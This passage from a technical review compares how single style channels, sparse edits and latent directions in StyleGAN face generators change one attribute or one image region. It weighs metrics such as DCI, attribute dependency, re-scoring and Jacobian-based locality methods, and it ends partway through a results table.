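λ_C · D(G(s + Δs), t) + λ_ID · (1 − similarity of G(s) and G(s + Δs))

D is the distance between the embeddings of the image and the prompt t. The second term penalises edits that turn the face into someone else, using a face-recognition network to measure similarity. The loss is computed on 128 random images, and the resulting Δs works on any image.

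Kocasarı and colleagues compared a multi-channel direction with the best single channel for two prompts. A single channel was enough for "blonde", but for "mohawk" it failed and caused unrelated changes, such as added eyeglasses, while the multi-channel direction produced the hairstyle. The number of channels was not the only difference, since the single-channel search also used a second, neutral prompt and had no identity term. The evidence is also limited to a few pictures, with no score.

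StyleMC finds a direction in about five seconds, partly because it works at a resolution of 256×256. At 1,024×1,024, it would take 18 seconds. StyleCLIP needs four hours of preparation but can reuse it for every later prompt, so by these timings StyleMC takes less total computation until a user has tried about 2,880 prompts.

StyleMC's directions use several channels but are not necessarily sparse. The method leaves out the colour-output layers and the last few convolutions, but it can still change up to 5,760 channels, and its loss has no term that favours zeros in the direction. StyleMC is therefore better evidence that some edits need several channels than that they need only a few.

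### A short list of different channels

A user could also assemble a sparse direction by hand, given a short list of useful channels with few duplicates. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (Simsar, Kocasari et al., 2022) builds such a list without labels or text. The method raises and lowers each channel in 128 generated images, records how much each image changes and where, and clusters channels with similar effects.

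The method then picks channels one by one to maximise a score with two parts. The first part, coverage, rewards channels that resemble many others. The second rewards variety:

Σ over clusters of log(1 + total reward of the channels chosen from that cluster)

A channel's reward is the size of the visible change it makes. Suppose one cluster has channels with rewards of 5 and 4, and another has a channel with a reward of 3. Choosing the first channel adds log 6 ≈ 1.79 to the variety part of the score. After that, the second would add only log 10 − log 6 ≈ 0.51, but the third would add log 4 ≈ 1.39 despite its smaller effect on the image. Without this part of the score, the top 25 channels for portraits covered only two regions of the image. Picking the best channel at each step guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible score, though the score is only a stand-in for usefulness.

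Simsar and colleagues asked 25 people to rate the top ten edits from three methods on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | GANSpace | SeFa | Selected channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| How disentangled is the change? | 2.46 | 2.91 | 4.32 |
| How meaningful is it? | 3.45 | 3.26 | 4.20 |

The gap in disentanglement is large, but the comparison used GANSpace's default settings, and Härkönen and colleagues got many of their cleanest edits by choosing layers for each component. In a second test, participants rated the variety of channels for clothing, hair and the mouth. The selected channels scored 4.32, 4.35 and 3.64, against 2.26, 2.68 and 2.16 for channels from Wu and colleagues' search. That search was not designed to avoid duplicates, so the result mainly shows that the clustering works.

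The method selects channels but doesn't combine them, a step Simsar and colleagues leave to future work. Sun and colleagues group channels with this method and add a filter, using a vision-language model to check each cluster's effect and discard clusters without a clear meaning.

### Correlations from the text model

CLIP learned from captioned photographs, where attributes occur together, so a direction that follows CLIP may follow those correlations too. A threshold can't always remove them, because it can't drop a channel while keeping a less relevant one. If the wrinkle channel in the invented example had a relevance of 0.65 for "gray hair", no value of β would keep the hair channel and drop the wrinkle channel.

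In *Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured such side effects in StyleCLIP's latent mapper, which works in W+ and has no channel threshold. They normalised each change in CLIP's distance by the range found across a set of face images. The prompt "blue eyes" moved faces 0.49 towards "blue eyes" but also 0.36 towards "wide eyes". "Grey hair" moved them 0.49 towards its target and 0.26 towards "white skin". The changes were also visible in the pictures.

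Their remedy uses CLIP to predict the side effects. It collects up to 100 training images that best match the prompt, finds attributes that are unusually common among them, and adds a penalty for changing the top ten. With the penalty, the blue-eyes edit moved faces 0.25 towards its target and 0.12 towards "wide eyes", so the side effect was about half the intended effect, down from about three-quarters. For gray hair and white skin, it fell from 54% to 18%. But CLIP supplies both the penalty and the evaluation, so these figures can't be used to detect correlations that CLIP measures wrongly.

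StyleMC's identity term is another way to limit unwanted changes. Kocasarı and colleagues found that adding makeup tended to make faces look younger, and they increase the term's weight to suppress such changes. This helps when the unwanted change alters who the person appears to be, but it also works against prompts that require a new identity, so they lower the weight for those prompts.

CLIP can also reward changes that nobody can see. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) notes that simply minimising the distance between an image and a prompt can produce meaningless pixel changes that raise CLIP's score. A common fix is to compare the change in the image with a change in the text, as StyleCLIP's global directions do. The user then has to write a neutral description, which *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces*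 (2023) counts as a drawback.

### Sparsity in W+

In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025) trace the remaining side effects to dense edits. They tested Xu and colleagues' mapper by adding bangs to a male face, a hard case because bangs occur mostly on women in the training data. The edit changed the layers associated with hair, as intended, but it also changed early layers associated with gender and face shape and late layers associated with makeup. The man's face acquired traces of makeup and looked like a different person.

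They blame the mapper's L2 penalty, which, like the one in Bau and colleagues' search for units, doesn't tend to produce zeros. A change of 1 in a single number has length 1, while a change of 0.5 in each of two numbers has length 0.71, so the penalty is smaller when an edit is spread out. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values, is 1 for both changes.

The paper's abstract describes an L1 penalty, but the paper tests a stricter rule that sets the edit to zero in layers 0–3 and 8–17 of W+ and leaves layers 4–7, the hair layers, as the mapper predicted them. This lowered the L1 measure from 0.152 to 0.041 and the L2 norm from 23.1 to 13.2. The L1 figures must be averages over the edit's entries, since a summed L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm. On that reading, the average absolute change in the original edit was about 0.18 in the hair layers and 0.14 in the other fourteen, which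 supports the diagnosis that the edit was dense.

The figures support the remedy less strongly. Shabrina and colleagues report that changes in "gender" and "makeup" fell almost to zero, but they measured these as changes in the layers that the mask switches off. They show edited images of only one man and one woman, whose faces do look better preserved.

The mask is also much coarser than StyleCLIP's threshold. It lets all 3,072 styles controlled by the four open layers change, a third of the total. In Shen and colleagues' layer tests on the first StyleGAN, the same layers substantially affected smiling and age, so this kind of mask can't separate those attributes from hair.

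### Choosing how sparse to be

Xu and colleagues object that setting StyleCLIP's threshold takes trial and error for each edit. Patashnik and colleagues start by fixing the number of active channels. This gives a reasonable first picture but doesn't determine the right threshold, because changing hair colour and changing age require different numbers of channels.

The alternatives also require manual choices. Kocasarı and colleagues vary the weight of StyleMC's identity term between 0.1 and 6, and Shabrina and colleagues chose their open layers to suit hairstyles. Xu and colleagues come closest to avoiding such choices because they use the same settings for every prompt. But their penalty weakens the intended change, so a user may still have to increase the strength.

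Patashnik and colleagues present the adjustable threshold as an advantage. Someone who types "gray hair" may want only the hair colour to change, or may want the person to look older. The prompt is the same in both cases, so no rule based on the prompt alone could choose the right threshold for both.

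## Which control changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone?

When a prompt for gray hair also adds wrinkles, the side effect is visible in a single picture, but comparing families of controls requires measurements over many pictures. One measure, DCI, scores the coordinates of a latent space without editing any images. Two others, attribute dependency and re-scoring, measure what else changed in edited images.

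### Scoring the axes of a space

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed DCI in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) lays out the computation, which has four steps:

1. For each attribute, train a model that predicts it from the latent code.
2. Collect the sizes of the learned weights in an importance matrix M. Its entry M_ij measures how much dimension i contributes to predicting attribute j.
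3. For each dimension, divide its row of M by the row's total to get shares P_ij. The disentanglement of the dimension is Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_F P_ij, where F is the number of attributes. It equals 1 if the dimension helps to predict only one attribute, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.
4. For each attribute, divide its column by the column's total to get shares Q_ij. The completeness of the attribute is Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Q_ij log_d Q_ij, where d is the number of dimensions. It equals 1 if a single dimension is enough for the prediction.

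The scores for a whole space are averages weighted by importance. A dimension that predicts nothing has a weight near zero, as *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) notes, so thousands of inert channels would not lower the scores. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions on new examples.

Take a space with three dimensions and two attributes:

| Dimension | Importance for smiling | Importance for gray hair | Disentanglement |
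|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The importances add up to 20, so the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the space's disentanglement score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. Completeness is only about 0.45 because each attribute depends on two of the three dimensions.

Wu and colleagues computed these scores for the StyleGAN2 portrait model. They generated 500,000 images, ran 40 attribute classifiers on them and kept the 31 attributes with more than 5% positive and more than 5% negative results. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of images with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest, half for training and half for testing.

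A separate run covered W+. To make codes that use its extra freedom, they joined 18 random w codes into one. The pictures looked less natural, and only 25 attributes remained common enough to include. The two runs used different images, so scores are comparable only within a run:

| Run | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
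| First | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Second | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Later studies found the same ranking. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) scored StyleGAN3, a redesigned successor to StyleGAN2. In the version trained on aligned faces, disentanglement rose from 0.37 in Z to 0.47 in W and 0.89 in S, and completeness rose from 0.27 to 0.43 and 0.76. All three StyleSpace authors also worked on this study, so it is not independent. *LatentSwap3D* (2022) tested GANs that generate faces in 3D. S scored higher than Z in two of them, and W scored higher than Z in a third.

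*SODA* (2023) also provides an outside check on the figures for W. It reports that the three scores for StyleGAN2 on celebrity faces average 68.7% in W and 69.1% in W+. Wu and colleagues' scores average 69.3% and 70.7%, which is close given the different set of faces.

The W+ result is less secure. Wu and colleagues built their W+ codes by joining random w codes. Alaluf and colleagues later did the same, but the images looked so unnatural that the team did not trust the classifiers' scores and left W+ out.

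### Good axes and good directions

DCI evaluates only the coordinate axes. Suppose a space has two coordinates, and the first determines smiling while the second determines gray hair. This space scores 1. If we describe the same codes by the sum and difference of the two numbers, each new coordinate helps equally to predict both attributes, and the score drops to 0. The generator has not changed, and increasing the sum and difference by the same amount still alters only the smile. InterFaceGAN could find that direction with either set of coordinates.

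W's score of 0.54 is therefore weak evidence about the best directions in W, since people rarely edit a face by changing just one of the 512 numbers in w. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) makes use of DCI's dependence on the choice of axes by learning new coordinates for W+ and assessing them with DCI.

In the first run, S cannot contain more information than W, because the styles are a fixed linear function of w. S has an advantage because of how it arranges that information and because it has many more dimensions. The toy generator with styles 2w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ shows both effects. If smiling depends on w₁ + w₂, predicting it from w requires both coordinates equally, so completeness in W is 0. The third style is enough to predict smiling by itself, so a model fitted to use few inputs gives S a completeness of 1. A model fitted to spread its weights would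 use all three styles and give S a lower score, though it would predict smiling just as well.

A more basic problem is that DCI measures prediction, not control. In this example, the generator might draw the smile using only the first two channels. DCI could still give the third channel full credit, even though changing it wouldn't affect the smile.

Having more dimensions also raises the completeness score. An attribute that depends equally on 15 dimensions scores 0.57 in a space of 512 dimensions but 0.70 in a space of 9,088, because the base of the logarithm is larger. This could account for almost half of the gap between W's 0.57 and S's 0.87. The rest is a real difference in concentration, since S's score corresponds to an attribute that depends on about three dimensions, compared with 15 for W. W+ and S have almost the same number of dimensions, and W+'s score of 0.64 corresponds to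 about 27 dimensions, while S's 0.81 corresponds to about six.

Disentanglement does not have this problem, because its logarithm depends on the number of attributes. W's score of 0.54 corresponds to a dimension that helps equally with about five of the 31 attributes, and S's 0.75 to one that helps equally with two or three. So even in S, a typical important channel is not specific to one attribute. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the list includes attributes that exclude each other, like black hair and gray hair.

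*Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) also objects that the disentanglement score can be perfect even when some attributes aren't captured. For example, it would be perfect if every useful dimension predicted only smiling and none captured age. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the score by the rank of the importance matrix divided by the number of attributes. The correction would probably make little difference for S, because its informativeness of 0.99 means the styles predict nearly all the attributes well.

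The DCI results are good evidence that individual coordinates correspond to single attributes more closely in S than in W, which is useful to anyone who wants to edit one coordinate at a time. They do not show that a channel is a better control than a well-chosen direction.

### Measuring what an edit changes

Wu and colleagues therefore introduced attribute dependency (AD), which measures the side effects of an edit. They change an image until the classifier for the target attribute t responds by a set amount, then see how much the classifiers for the other k attributes respond:

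mean-AD = E[ (1/k) Σ |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ) ], summed over all attributes i except t

Here lᵢ is the classifier's logit, its raw output before conversion to a probability, and σ(lᵢ) is the logit's standard deviation over many generated images. Wu and colleagues' own formula has no absolute-value signs, but without them an increase in one attribute could cancel a decrease in another. Max-AD uses the largest change across attributes instead of the average.

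Logits are better than probabilities for measuring how much an attribute changes, because probabilities barely change once a classifier is confident. For a lipstick classifier, logits of 4 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 98.2% and 99.8%, although the second image may show much stronger lipstick.

Suppose two controls both change the gray-hair logit by one standard deviation. The first changes the age logit by 2.4, and that logit has a standard deviation of 4, so the normalised change is 0.6. With two more attributes, the results might be:

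| Control | Age | Eyeglasses | Smiling | Mean-AD | Max-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first control has a lower mean-AD but a higher max-AD. The better choice depends on whether the user considers one large side effect worse than several small ones.

Wu and colleagues compared single channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN directions. For each target attribute, they ranked 500,000 images from those that showed it most strongly to those that showed it least. They edited images from the third quarter of the ranking, which showed the attribute weakly or not at all. The last quarter was less suitable because edits to those images were less likely to look realistic.

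For each image, a bisection search adjusted the strength of the edit until the target logit had moved by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation, within a small tolerance. Without this matching, a control could appear disentangled just by changing the image very little. Another group of images kept the same codes but received new random noise, to measure how much the classifiers' outputs fluctuate when nothing relevant has changed. All three methods were scored on the same 3,000 images.

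Single channels had the lowest mean-AD for gender, gray hair and lipstick at every strength, and also did better on max-AD. They also changed the person's identity the least, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the sample pictures, InterFaceGAN's gray-hair edit added wrinkles, and its lipstick edit made the person look like someone else. GANSpace's lipstick edit lightened the face.

### A test on favourable attributes

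The test covered only gender, gray hair and lipstick, the attributes for which all three methods had a control. Each was therefore known to have a good channel, but only 16 of the 26 attributes in Wu and colleagues' search had one. The test provides no evidence about age, where an editor has to choose between a direction and several channels.

The way controls were selected also favoured channels. Wu and colleagues inspected up to 30 channels per attribute and counted only those with disentangled effects. InterFaceGAN uses whatever direction its classifier produces, with no similar check. GANSpace's controls were also selected by hand, but from a different set of candidates. A fairer comparison would use the same number of candidates for each method and test the selected controls on new images.

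The 3,000 images also included only those on which every method could make the required change, so a control that often failed on other images would not score lower.

The classifiers are themselves entangled. According to Wu and colleagues, the gray-hair classifier can miss gray hair on a woman, and the lipstick classifier can miss lipstick on a man. They reduce this problem by measuring changes in the logit and ignoring the logit's sign, but the matching still depends on the same classifiers. A direction that makes a face more feminine may raise the lipstick score without adding much lipstick, so it could reach the target with less lipstick than the single channel needs, while the change in gender counts as a side effect.

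For the same reason, even a perfect control could have an AD above 0. The 31 attributes include heavy makeup, so adding lipstick alone should raise at least one other score. They do not include pale skin, which was too rare in the generated images, so no classifier specifically measured this visible effect of GANSpace's lipstick edit. These errors affect all three methods, and it is hard to tell which they favour. The agreement with the face-recognition network makes it less likely that they explain the whole result.

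### Side effects of directions

Re-scoring, the test that exposed SeFa's missing eyeglasses direction, is a simpler relative of AD. It records the average change in each classifier's score as codes move along a direction. Shen and Zhou's results for the Progressive GAN include the side effects of both methods:

| Method | Direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | Pose | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
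| InterFaceGAN | Gender | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN | Age | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN | Eyeglasses | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SeFa | Pose | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| SeFa | Gender | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa | Age | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| SeFa | Eyeglasses | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction changes the gender score by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24, so its main measured effect is to make faces look male. The gender direction raises the eyeglasses score by only 0.08. The pose and smiling directions change other attributes much less than the eyeglasses direction does. The smiling direction raises the smile score by 0.60 and changes no other score by more than 0.07.

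SeFa's eyeglasses row merely repeats its gender row. Labels clearly helped here, though they did not prevent large side effects.

Unlike AD, re-scoring does not compare edits that change the target attribute by the same amount, so the ratio of side effect to intended effect is more informative than either number alone. InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction changes the gender score 1.5 times as much as the eyeglasses score.

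Directions in StyleGAN's W space change less of the face than directions in Z. Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how much each edit changed identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The age edit scored 0.53 in the Progressive GAN, 0.47 in StyleGAN's Z space and 0.28 in W. W also had the lowest score for smiling, gender and eyeglasses, but not for pose, where it scored 0.46 against 0.41 in Z.

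### Comparing directions found without labels

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with GANSpace in a StyleGAN trained on portraits. SeFa scored 0.38 on re-scoring and GANSpace 0.33. In a user study of 2,000 edits, people judged which method changed a particular attribute more adequately, choosing SeFa 59% of the time and GANSpace 41%. Their choices measured success on the target more than side effects. The evidence on side effects is a set of sample pictures, in which SeFa kept identity and skin colour more stable than GANSpace did when turning the head.

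Replacing GANSpace's PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) may also help. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) tried this on two face generators in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*. Judging by eye, they found StyleGAN2's edits much better disentangled with 100 independent components than with 20, and found directions for weight, brightness and background that PCA had missed.

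Their numerical measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of images. They computed it between 1,000 original pictures and their edited versions:

| Method in StyleGAN2 | Moderate edits | Strong edits |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, 500 components | 25.26 | 33.33 |
| ICA, 20 components | 25.48 | 35.16 |
| ICA, 100 components | 20.13 | 25.43 |

A lower FID means that the edited pictures, as a group, stayed closer to the originals. An edit that changed nothing would have the lowest FID, so the improvement with 100 components could mean that the edits were cleaner or just weaker. In a lightweight GAN, PCA and ICA had nearly the same FID. These results justify testing ICA with AD or re-scoring before preferring it to PCA.

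### Entangled controls and correlated data

A generator is meant to imitate its training photographs, so it should reproduce any correlation between age and eyeglasses in them. That correlation describes how often the attributes occur together across generated faces, but does not determine how an edit changes one face. If the generator can produce young and old faces both with and without eyeglasses, a control can in principle change either attribute alone.

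Doubinsky and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating the two effects, because their balanced samples leave the generator unchanged and alter only the fitted directions. The table lists the effects of the eyeglasses direction. Negative numbers for age mean that the face looks older:

| Generator and space | How they fitted the direction | Eyeglasses | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
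| Progressive GAN, Z | InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| Progressive GAN, Z | InterFaceGAN with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Progressive GAN, Z | Balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| StyleGAN, Z | InterFaceGAN | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Balanced sample | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| StyleGAN, W | InterFaceGAN | 0.51 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| StyleGAN, W | Balanced sample | 0.63 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

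In the Progressive GAN, fitting the direction to balanced samples reduced its effect on gender from 0.34 to 0.07, while the intended effect fell only from 0.39 to 0.32. Most of this entanglement therefore came from the original direction, and the same generator contained a better one. The directions fitted this way were also nearly perpendicular to each other, which Doubinsky and colleagues had not expected.

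In W, the ordinary direction was already much cleaner, and balancing made little difference to gender. This matters for the AD comparison because a dense direction can change almost every style channel and still have few side effects on the measured attributes.

Age is still difficult to change without also changing gender. With balanced samples, the age direction in W changed the age score by 0.20 and the gender score by 0.15. In the Progressive GAN, the two changes were 0.14 and 0.13. The generator may link the two attributes in a way that no straight direction can undo, or the classifiers may confuse them. We can't tell which by re-scoring, because the same classifiers label the examples and measure the result.

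Chen and colleagues found single W codes for rare faces that reproduced the rare combinations of attributes well, which is evidence that StyleGAN2 can generate them. W therefore contains old faces without eyeglasses, but random sampling seldom produces them.

For an attribute as broad as age, a low AD could be a bad sign, since it might mean that the hair and skin had stayed the same.

### Later comparisons of channels with directions

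The most useful comparison from a separate group is the user study by Simsar and colleagues, in which single channels scored far higher for disentanglement than directions from SeFa and GANSpace. Participants judged the images directly, so entangled classifiers could not affect the result. The automatic selection of channels also did not check for side effects. The researchers did some tuning for SeFa, trying four groups of layers and keeping the one with the most varied and meaningful directions.

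The study describes no step that matched the strength of the edits. A channel that changes only an earring will look more disentangled than a component that turns the head, even if each is the best available control for its attribute. The study compared the top ten controls of each method, not controls for the same ten attributes.

Alaluf and colleagues compared StyleGAN3 edits by eye. InterFaceGAN directions in W and StyleCLIP's learned mapper in W+ often changed more than intended. With the mapper, even making a face look angry usually altered the background. Directions in S preserved backgrounds and identity much better. But the S directions came from StyleCLIP's text-based search and the InterFaceGAN directions came from classifiers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the space from that of the search method. The S directions also involved several channels, so the results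 are better evidence for sparse directions than for single channels.

The newest work mostly assumes that channels are disentangled. Sun and colleagues, who take their controls from StyleSpace, report DCI disentanglement scores for complete editing systems. On portraits, their system scored 0.76. The next-best GAN-based system, which changes the generator's parameters, scored 0.60, and an encoder that converts photographs into W+ codes scored 0.36. These systems differ in their generators, encoders and representations, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of using channels.

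Two studies from 2025 provide even less evidence about side effects. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* used inspection to identify channels for features such as eye size. *Generative Fields* tested how concentrated an edit is, not whether each style channel affects a single attribute.

### A comparison that could decide

A fair test has to score directions and channels in the same way. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) takes directions from GANSpace, SeFa and other searches in StyleGAN2 and trains an encoder to recover an image's position along each of them. This makes each direction an axis, which removes the main objection to comparing W and S with DCI. The paper then scores the encoder on synthetic pictures with known properties. One of its measures, the mutual information gap, is how much more information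 the best coordinate gives about a property than the second-best does. On pictures of cars, GANSpace's directions scored higher on average than any competing method.

*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021) also used an encoder and included DCI among its measures. The same procedure could include single style channels and sparse directions. An encoder represents images but doesn't edit them, so the test would also need edits matched by how much they change the target attribute.

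Synthetic pictures would let researchers separate the effects of the control from those of the data. They could train one generator on pictures in which all properties vary independently and another on pictures in which two of them usually occur together. In each generator, they would look for the best channel, sparse direction and dense direction, using the same labels and number of attempts. They would measure side effects with a classifier trained only on the independent pictures, so that it would not learn the planted correlation.

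If only the directions fitted to unbalanced samples got worse in the second generator, the problem would lie in the fitting, and balancing the samples would fix it. If directions fitted to balanced samples also got worse while the channels still changed one attribute at a time, channels would have an advantage that better fitting could not remove. A test on real faces would also have to choose its attributes in advance and include ones like age, for which nobody has found a suitable channel.

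## Which control stays inside one region of the image?

A lipstick classifier can miss a change in the wallpaper behind a face, so researchers check whether an edit stays in a chosen region by comparing pixels or feature maps inside and outside it. Units, style channels and latent directions may differ in how local their edits are because they act on the generator in different ways.

### What each edit can reach

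Bau and colleagues choose the locations where they set a unit's value, but an object does not appear everywhere they try this. The edit has a blurry border because each location in a feature map corresponds to a whole patch of the image, and the patch is larger in coarser layers (Collins, Bala and colleagues, 2020, *Editing in Style*). Later convolutions also mix neighbouring locations, which spreads the change further.

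Editing a style channel changes the image only where that channel's feature map is active. The effect of a lip channel therefore follows the mouth when the head turns, without anyone drawing a mask. But the editor cannot apply the effect to only half of the mouth.

A direction in W changes styles in every layer, including the colour-output layers. Wu and colleagues found no colour-output channel with a localized effect. Strong random noise in these channels changed only colours, and in the late layers it changed them over the entire image. An edit in W can therefore look local only if its effects elsewhere cancel or are too small to notice. This is possible because the noise was typically 15 times each channel's normal variation, and an ordinary edit changes colours much less. But there is no particular reason to expect local edits from a direction found without regard to location.

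### Testing every style channel

Wu and colleagues tested which style channels act consistently in one region. Dissection compares an object's location with the places where a unit is active, while this test uses the places where changing a channel would alter the image:

1. Sample 1,000 style codes and generate their images.
2. For each image and channel, use back-propagation to compute a gradient map, which records how strongly a tiny change in the channel would affect each part of the image. The map has 32×32 cells.
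3. Label the regions of the image, such as hair and mouth, with a segmentation network. Each cell takes the label that covers most of it.
4. For each region, keep only the cells with the strongest gradients, as many as the region has.
5. Count how many of these cells lie in the region, and divide by the square of the region's size.
6. Record the region with the highest score. A channel counts as locally active if the same region wins in most of the images and the runner-up wins at most half as often.

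Squaring the size in step 5 favours small regions. Suppose hair fills 200 cells and the mouth 10. A channel with 120 of its 200 strongest cells in the hair scores 120/200² = 0.003 for hair. If one of its 10 strongest cells lies in the mouth, it scores 1/10² = 0.01 for the mouth, which is higher. Despite this bias, clothes and hair, both usually large regions, account for more than half of the locally active channels for faces.

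More seriously, the test finds where a channel acts most strongly but does not measure how much it changes the rest of the image. If the gradient were 5 in each of the mouth's 10 cells and 1 in each of the other 1,014, the 10 strongest cells would match the mouth perfectly, yet 95% of the total gradient would lie outside it. Wu and colleagues saw no effect on other regions in their sample edits, so this extreme case is probably not typical, but the test would not rule it out.

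### Most channels fail

The results differ greatly between generators:

| Generator | Channels tested | Locally active | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | Clothes, hair |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | Bed |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | Windows, wheels |

Even for faces, more than two-thirds of the channels that scale feature maps are not locally active. When the colour-output channels are included, only about 21% of StyleSpace channels are locally active. Most of the locally active channels are in the middle layers, with hardly any in the earliest or latest ones.

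A channel that fails the test may still change only part of the image, such as the border between hair and skin or something the segmentation network cannot label. The percentages also do not show that bedrooms are inherently harder to control locally than faces, because the two setups differ. The bedroom generator makes 128×128-pixel images, while the face generator makes 1,024×1,024-pixel images, and Wu and colleagues used a different segmentation network for bedrooms. The portraits are also aligned, so a channel that always acts at the same position will usually fall in the same region.

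A channel can pass the test and still not be a useful control. For each of nine regions of the portraits, Wu and colleagues examined the 20 channels with the highest overlap. They judged 62 of the 90 channels ranked in the top 10 for their region to be meaningful, but only 41 of the 90 ranked 11th to 20th. These judgments were subjective, and some of the channels may do similar things. The best channels are very specific. For example, separate channels control whether the ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring.

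The test also relies on gradients, which describe only very small changes. *Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing* (Pajouheshgar, Zhang and Süsstrunk, 2021) argues that gradient-based methods therefore do badly on strong edits. The paper compares StyleSpace edits with edits from its own method that change the image by the same perceptual distance. In its sample pictures of mouths and hair, the StyleSpace edits became distorted as that distance grew. The paper gives no score for this comparison.

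### Choosing a direction for its locality

Latent directions from InterFaceGAN or GANSpace tend to affect much of the image, but neither method was designed to keep changes local. A search for directions can include locality in its objective.

Pajouheshgar and colleagues score a direction by the share of the squared change in the feature maps that falls inside a region. They add up the scores for all the intermediate layers and adjust the direction to maximise the total, using 800 random codes and a segmentation network. The search works in Z, W, W+ or S and takes about two minutes per region. It evaluates actual edits instead of gradients, so it can account for the effects of larger steps. The evidence that the edits stay inside the region consists of pictures.

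Collins and colleagues had already found a way to choose channels for a region without a segmentation network. They cluster the activations of a 32×32 layer, which separates a face into parts such as eyes, nose and mouth. For each channel c, they compute M_c, the share of its squared activation that falls in the chosen part. They then copy the styles of the most relevant channels from a reference image, subject to a budget:

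Σ q_c(1 − M_c) ≤ ε

Here q_c is 1 for a channel copied in full and 0 for one left alone. If three channels have M values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, copying them in full counts as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 toward the budget, so a budget of 0.5 allows the first two. Collins and colleagues used budgets between 20 and 100. Since each channel counts as less than 1, these edits can involve dozens of channels or more.

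One test averaged the squared colour difference between original and edited images over 50,000 StyleGAN faces. Changes to the eyes and mouth were very localized, but changing the nose also slightly altered other parts of the face. For the same amount of change inside a region, the budgeted method changed the surroundings less than copying channels in proportion to their relevance.

### Keeping the surroundings still

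*Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) looks for directions using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each number in the latent code. For a region with Jacobian J, the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the directions that change the region most. The paper's method, LowRankGAN, first separates JᵀJ into a low-rank part, which it keeps, and a sparse part, which it treats as noise.

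It then does the same for the rest of the image. If the columns of B are the directions that affect the surroundings, a direction v for the eyes becomes

p = v − BBᵀv

This projection is the one InterFaceGAN uses to keep a second attribute fixed, except that it uses pixels instead of labels. It reduced the mean squared error outside the region from 0.0014 to 0.00099 for closing the eyes, and from 0.00063 to 0.00020 for closing the mouth. The comparison does not report the change inside the region, so some of the reduction may come from weaker edits. The edits were still strong enough to be useful, since directions computed from a single image closed the eyes or mouth in around 90% of 10,000 other faces.

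The number of directions that affect a region is hard to determine. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) varied the setting that separates signal from noise, and the estimated number kept falling until the part treated as noise was more than half the size of the original matrix. The user's choice of setting therefore partly determines which directions count as affecting a region.

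Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, avoid that choice. Their method, ReSeFa, looks for the direction n with the largest ratio of change inside the region to change outside it:

maximise (nᵀJ_fᵀJ_f n) / (nᵀJ_bᵀJ_b n)

J_f is the Jacobian of the chosen region, and J_b is the Jacobian of the surroundings. Suppose one direction changes the region by 3 and the surroundings by 3, while another changes them by 2 and 0.5. The squared change in the region divided by the squared change in the surroundings is 1 for the first direction and 16 for the second, so ReSeFa ranks the second higher even though it changes the region less. SeFa ranks directions by total change, so it would not favor the second.

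Zhu and colleagues compared the mean squared error outside the region, multiplied here by 10,000:

| Method | Close eyes | Close mouth | Lipstick | Big nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
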